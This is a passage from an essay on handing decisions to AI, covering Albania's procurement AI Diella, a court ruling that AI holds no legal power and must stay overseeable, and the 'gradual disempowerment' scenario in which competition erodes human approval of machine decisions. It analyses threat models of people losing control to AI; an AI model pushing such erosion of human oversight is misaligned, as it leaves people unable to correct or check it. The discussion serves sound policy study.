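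In practice, Rama delegated very little. Kayser-Bril points out in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a decree made Rama personally responsible for setting up and running Diella. Five months later, Diella was technically still a chatbot, as it had been when it started on the government's website, and an IT expert told Shehu there was no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. A government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, describes bringing AI into procurement as an aim for the autumn of the following year.

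Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that in November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement system in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents. He also announced a second AI, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand. That would put Diella at the advice grade of delegation, or perhaps at approval.

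The case therefore cannot show whether a machine would award contracts more honestly than people do, but it does show how much the outcome depends on who runs the machine. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking bribes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and the tenders in question did not cover Diella's development.

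The people who operate Diella have relatives they could favour, even if the software may not. Kayser-Bril warns that if nobody could audit the software, officials could change the code or the training data to favour particular bidders without leaving a trace. A bribed official, by contrast, has to meet somebody and hide the money. Letting losing bidders check the process by hand would remove much of this danger, but it would also sacrifice some of the speed that the machine was supposed to bring.

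Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two decrees that concerned Diella. The court rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons a month later, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). It held that Diella is a tool with no legal personality, and that using AI cannot transfer or replace powers that the law gives to officials. Whoever holds a power remains responsible for how a machine exercises it. Institutions must also oversee their AI systems and be able to suspend them if someone may have tampered with the data.

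ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains that the court ruled only that it had no jurisdiction to review the appointment on the grounds the opposition gave, not that the appointment was constitutional. Under the court's principles, a computer could never hold power of its own, which would rule out the full form of the administrator view. An official could still approve a hundred of the machine's rankings a day and answer for all of them, but holding him responsible is fair only if he has the time and knowledge to check them.

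### Control that nobody hands over

A court can review a decree that hands decisions to machines, but the handover may happen without one. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any hostile machine or sudden breakthrough. These institutions serve people partly because they need human participation. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens has a reason to keep them healthy and employed. That reason would weaken if machines did most of the work and their owners paid most of the tax.

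Competition could drive each step. Suppose ten insurers have staff who approve every decision their software makes. One insurer dismisses these staff, settles claims in a minute instead of a week, and wins customers from the other nine, who then dismiss their staff too. Each insurer may have preferred that all ten keep their staff, just as each skipper preferred that nobody overfish.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version of this process, in which machines take over paid jobs and people can no longer afford the basics. Because no single machine or event causes the harm, the paper suggests that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. That would prevent poverty, but people could still have no say in how decisions are made.

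*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that accounts of this kind depend on uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines still needed human colleagues, people would keep much of their bargaining power. People would also still own the machines and vote for the governments that regulate them. This last objection is strong only if ownership is widespread and elections are fair, so it is weak where a few companies own most of the machines and pay for most of the campaigns.

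Another reply is that machines aligned with their users would warn them if human approval of decisions was disappearing. But an insurer's machine might well warn the insurer that this was happening across the industry, and also advise it to dismiss its staff before its rivals dismissed theirs. Both the warning and the advice could be correct, so the warning alone might change nothing.

People have also reversed gradual losses of skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellites could do the job better, then resumed in 2015, partly in case an enemy disabled the satellites. It could resume because some people still knew how to teach the skill.

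Taking a decision back can become harder even if the machine stays the same. Suppose a repairable failure causes a loss of 200 in the first year, and this loss doubles every three years as experienced staff retire and nobody replaces them. With a 2 per cent yearly chance of failure, delegation stops being worthwhile once the loss exceeds 2,000, after about ten years. The ministry could not detect this change from the machine's record, which would still be excellent.

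The ministry could prevent this by having its staff keep setting a tenth of the catch limits. Yearly harm would rise from 60 to 64, because people set those limits less well. But if the practice kept the harm from a failure at 200, delegation would still reduce expected harm with a chance of failure of up to 18 per cent. A ministry has no competitors and could probably afford to keep the staff. An insurer whose rivals had dismissed theirs might not be able to, unless the law required all insurers to keep some.
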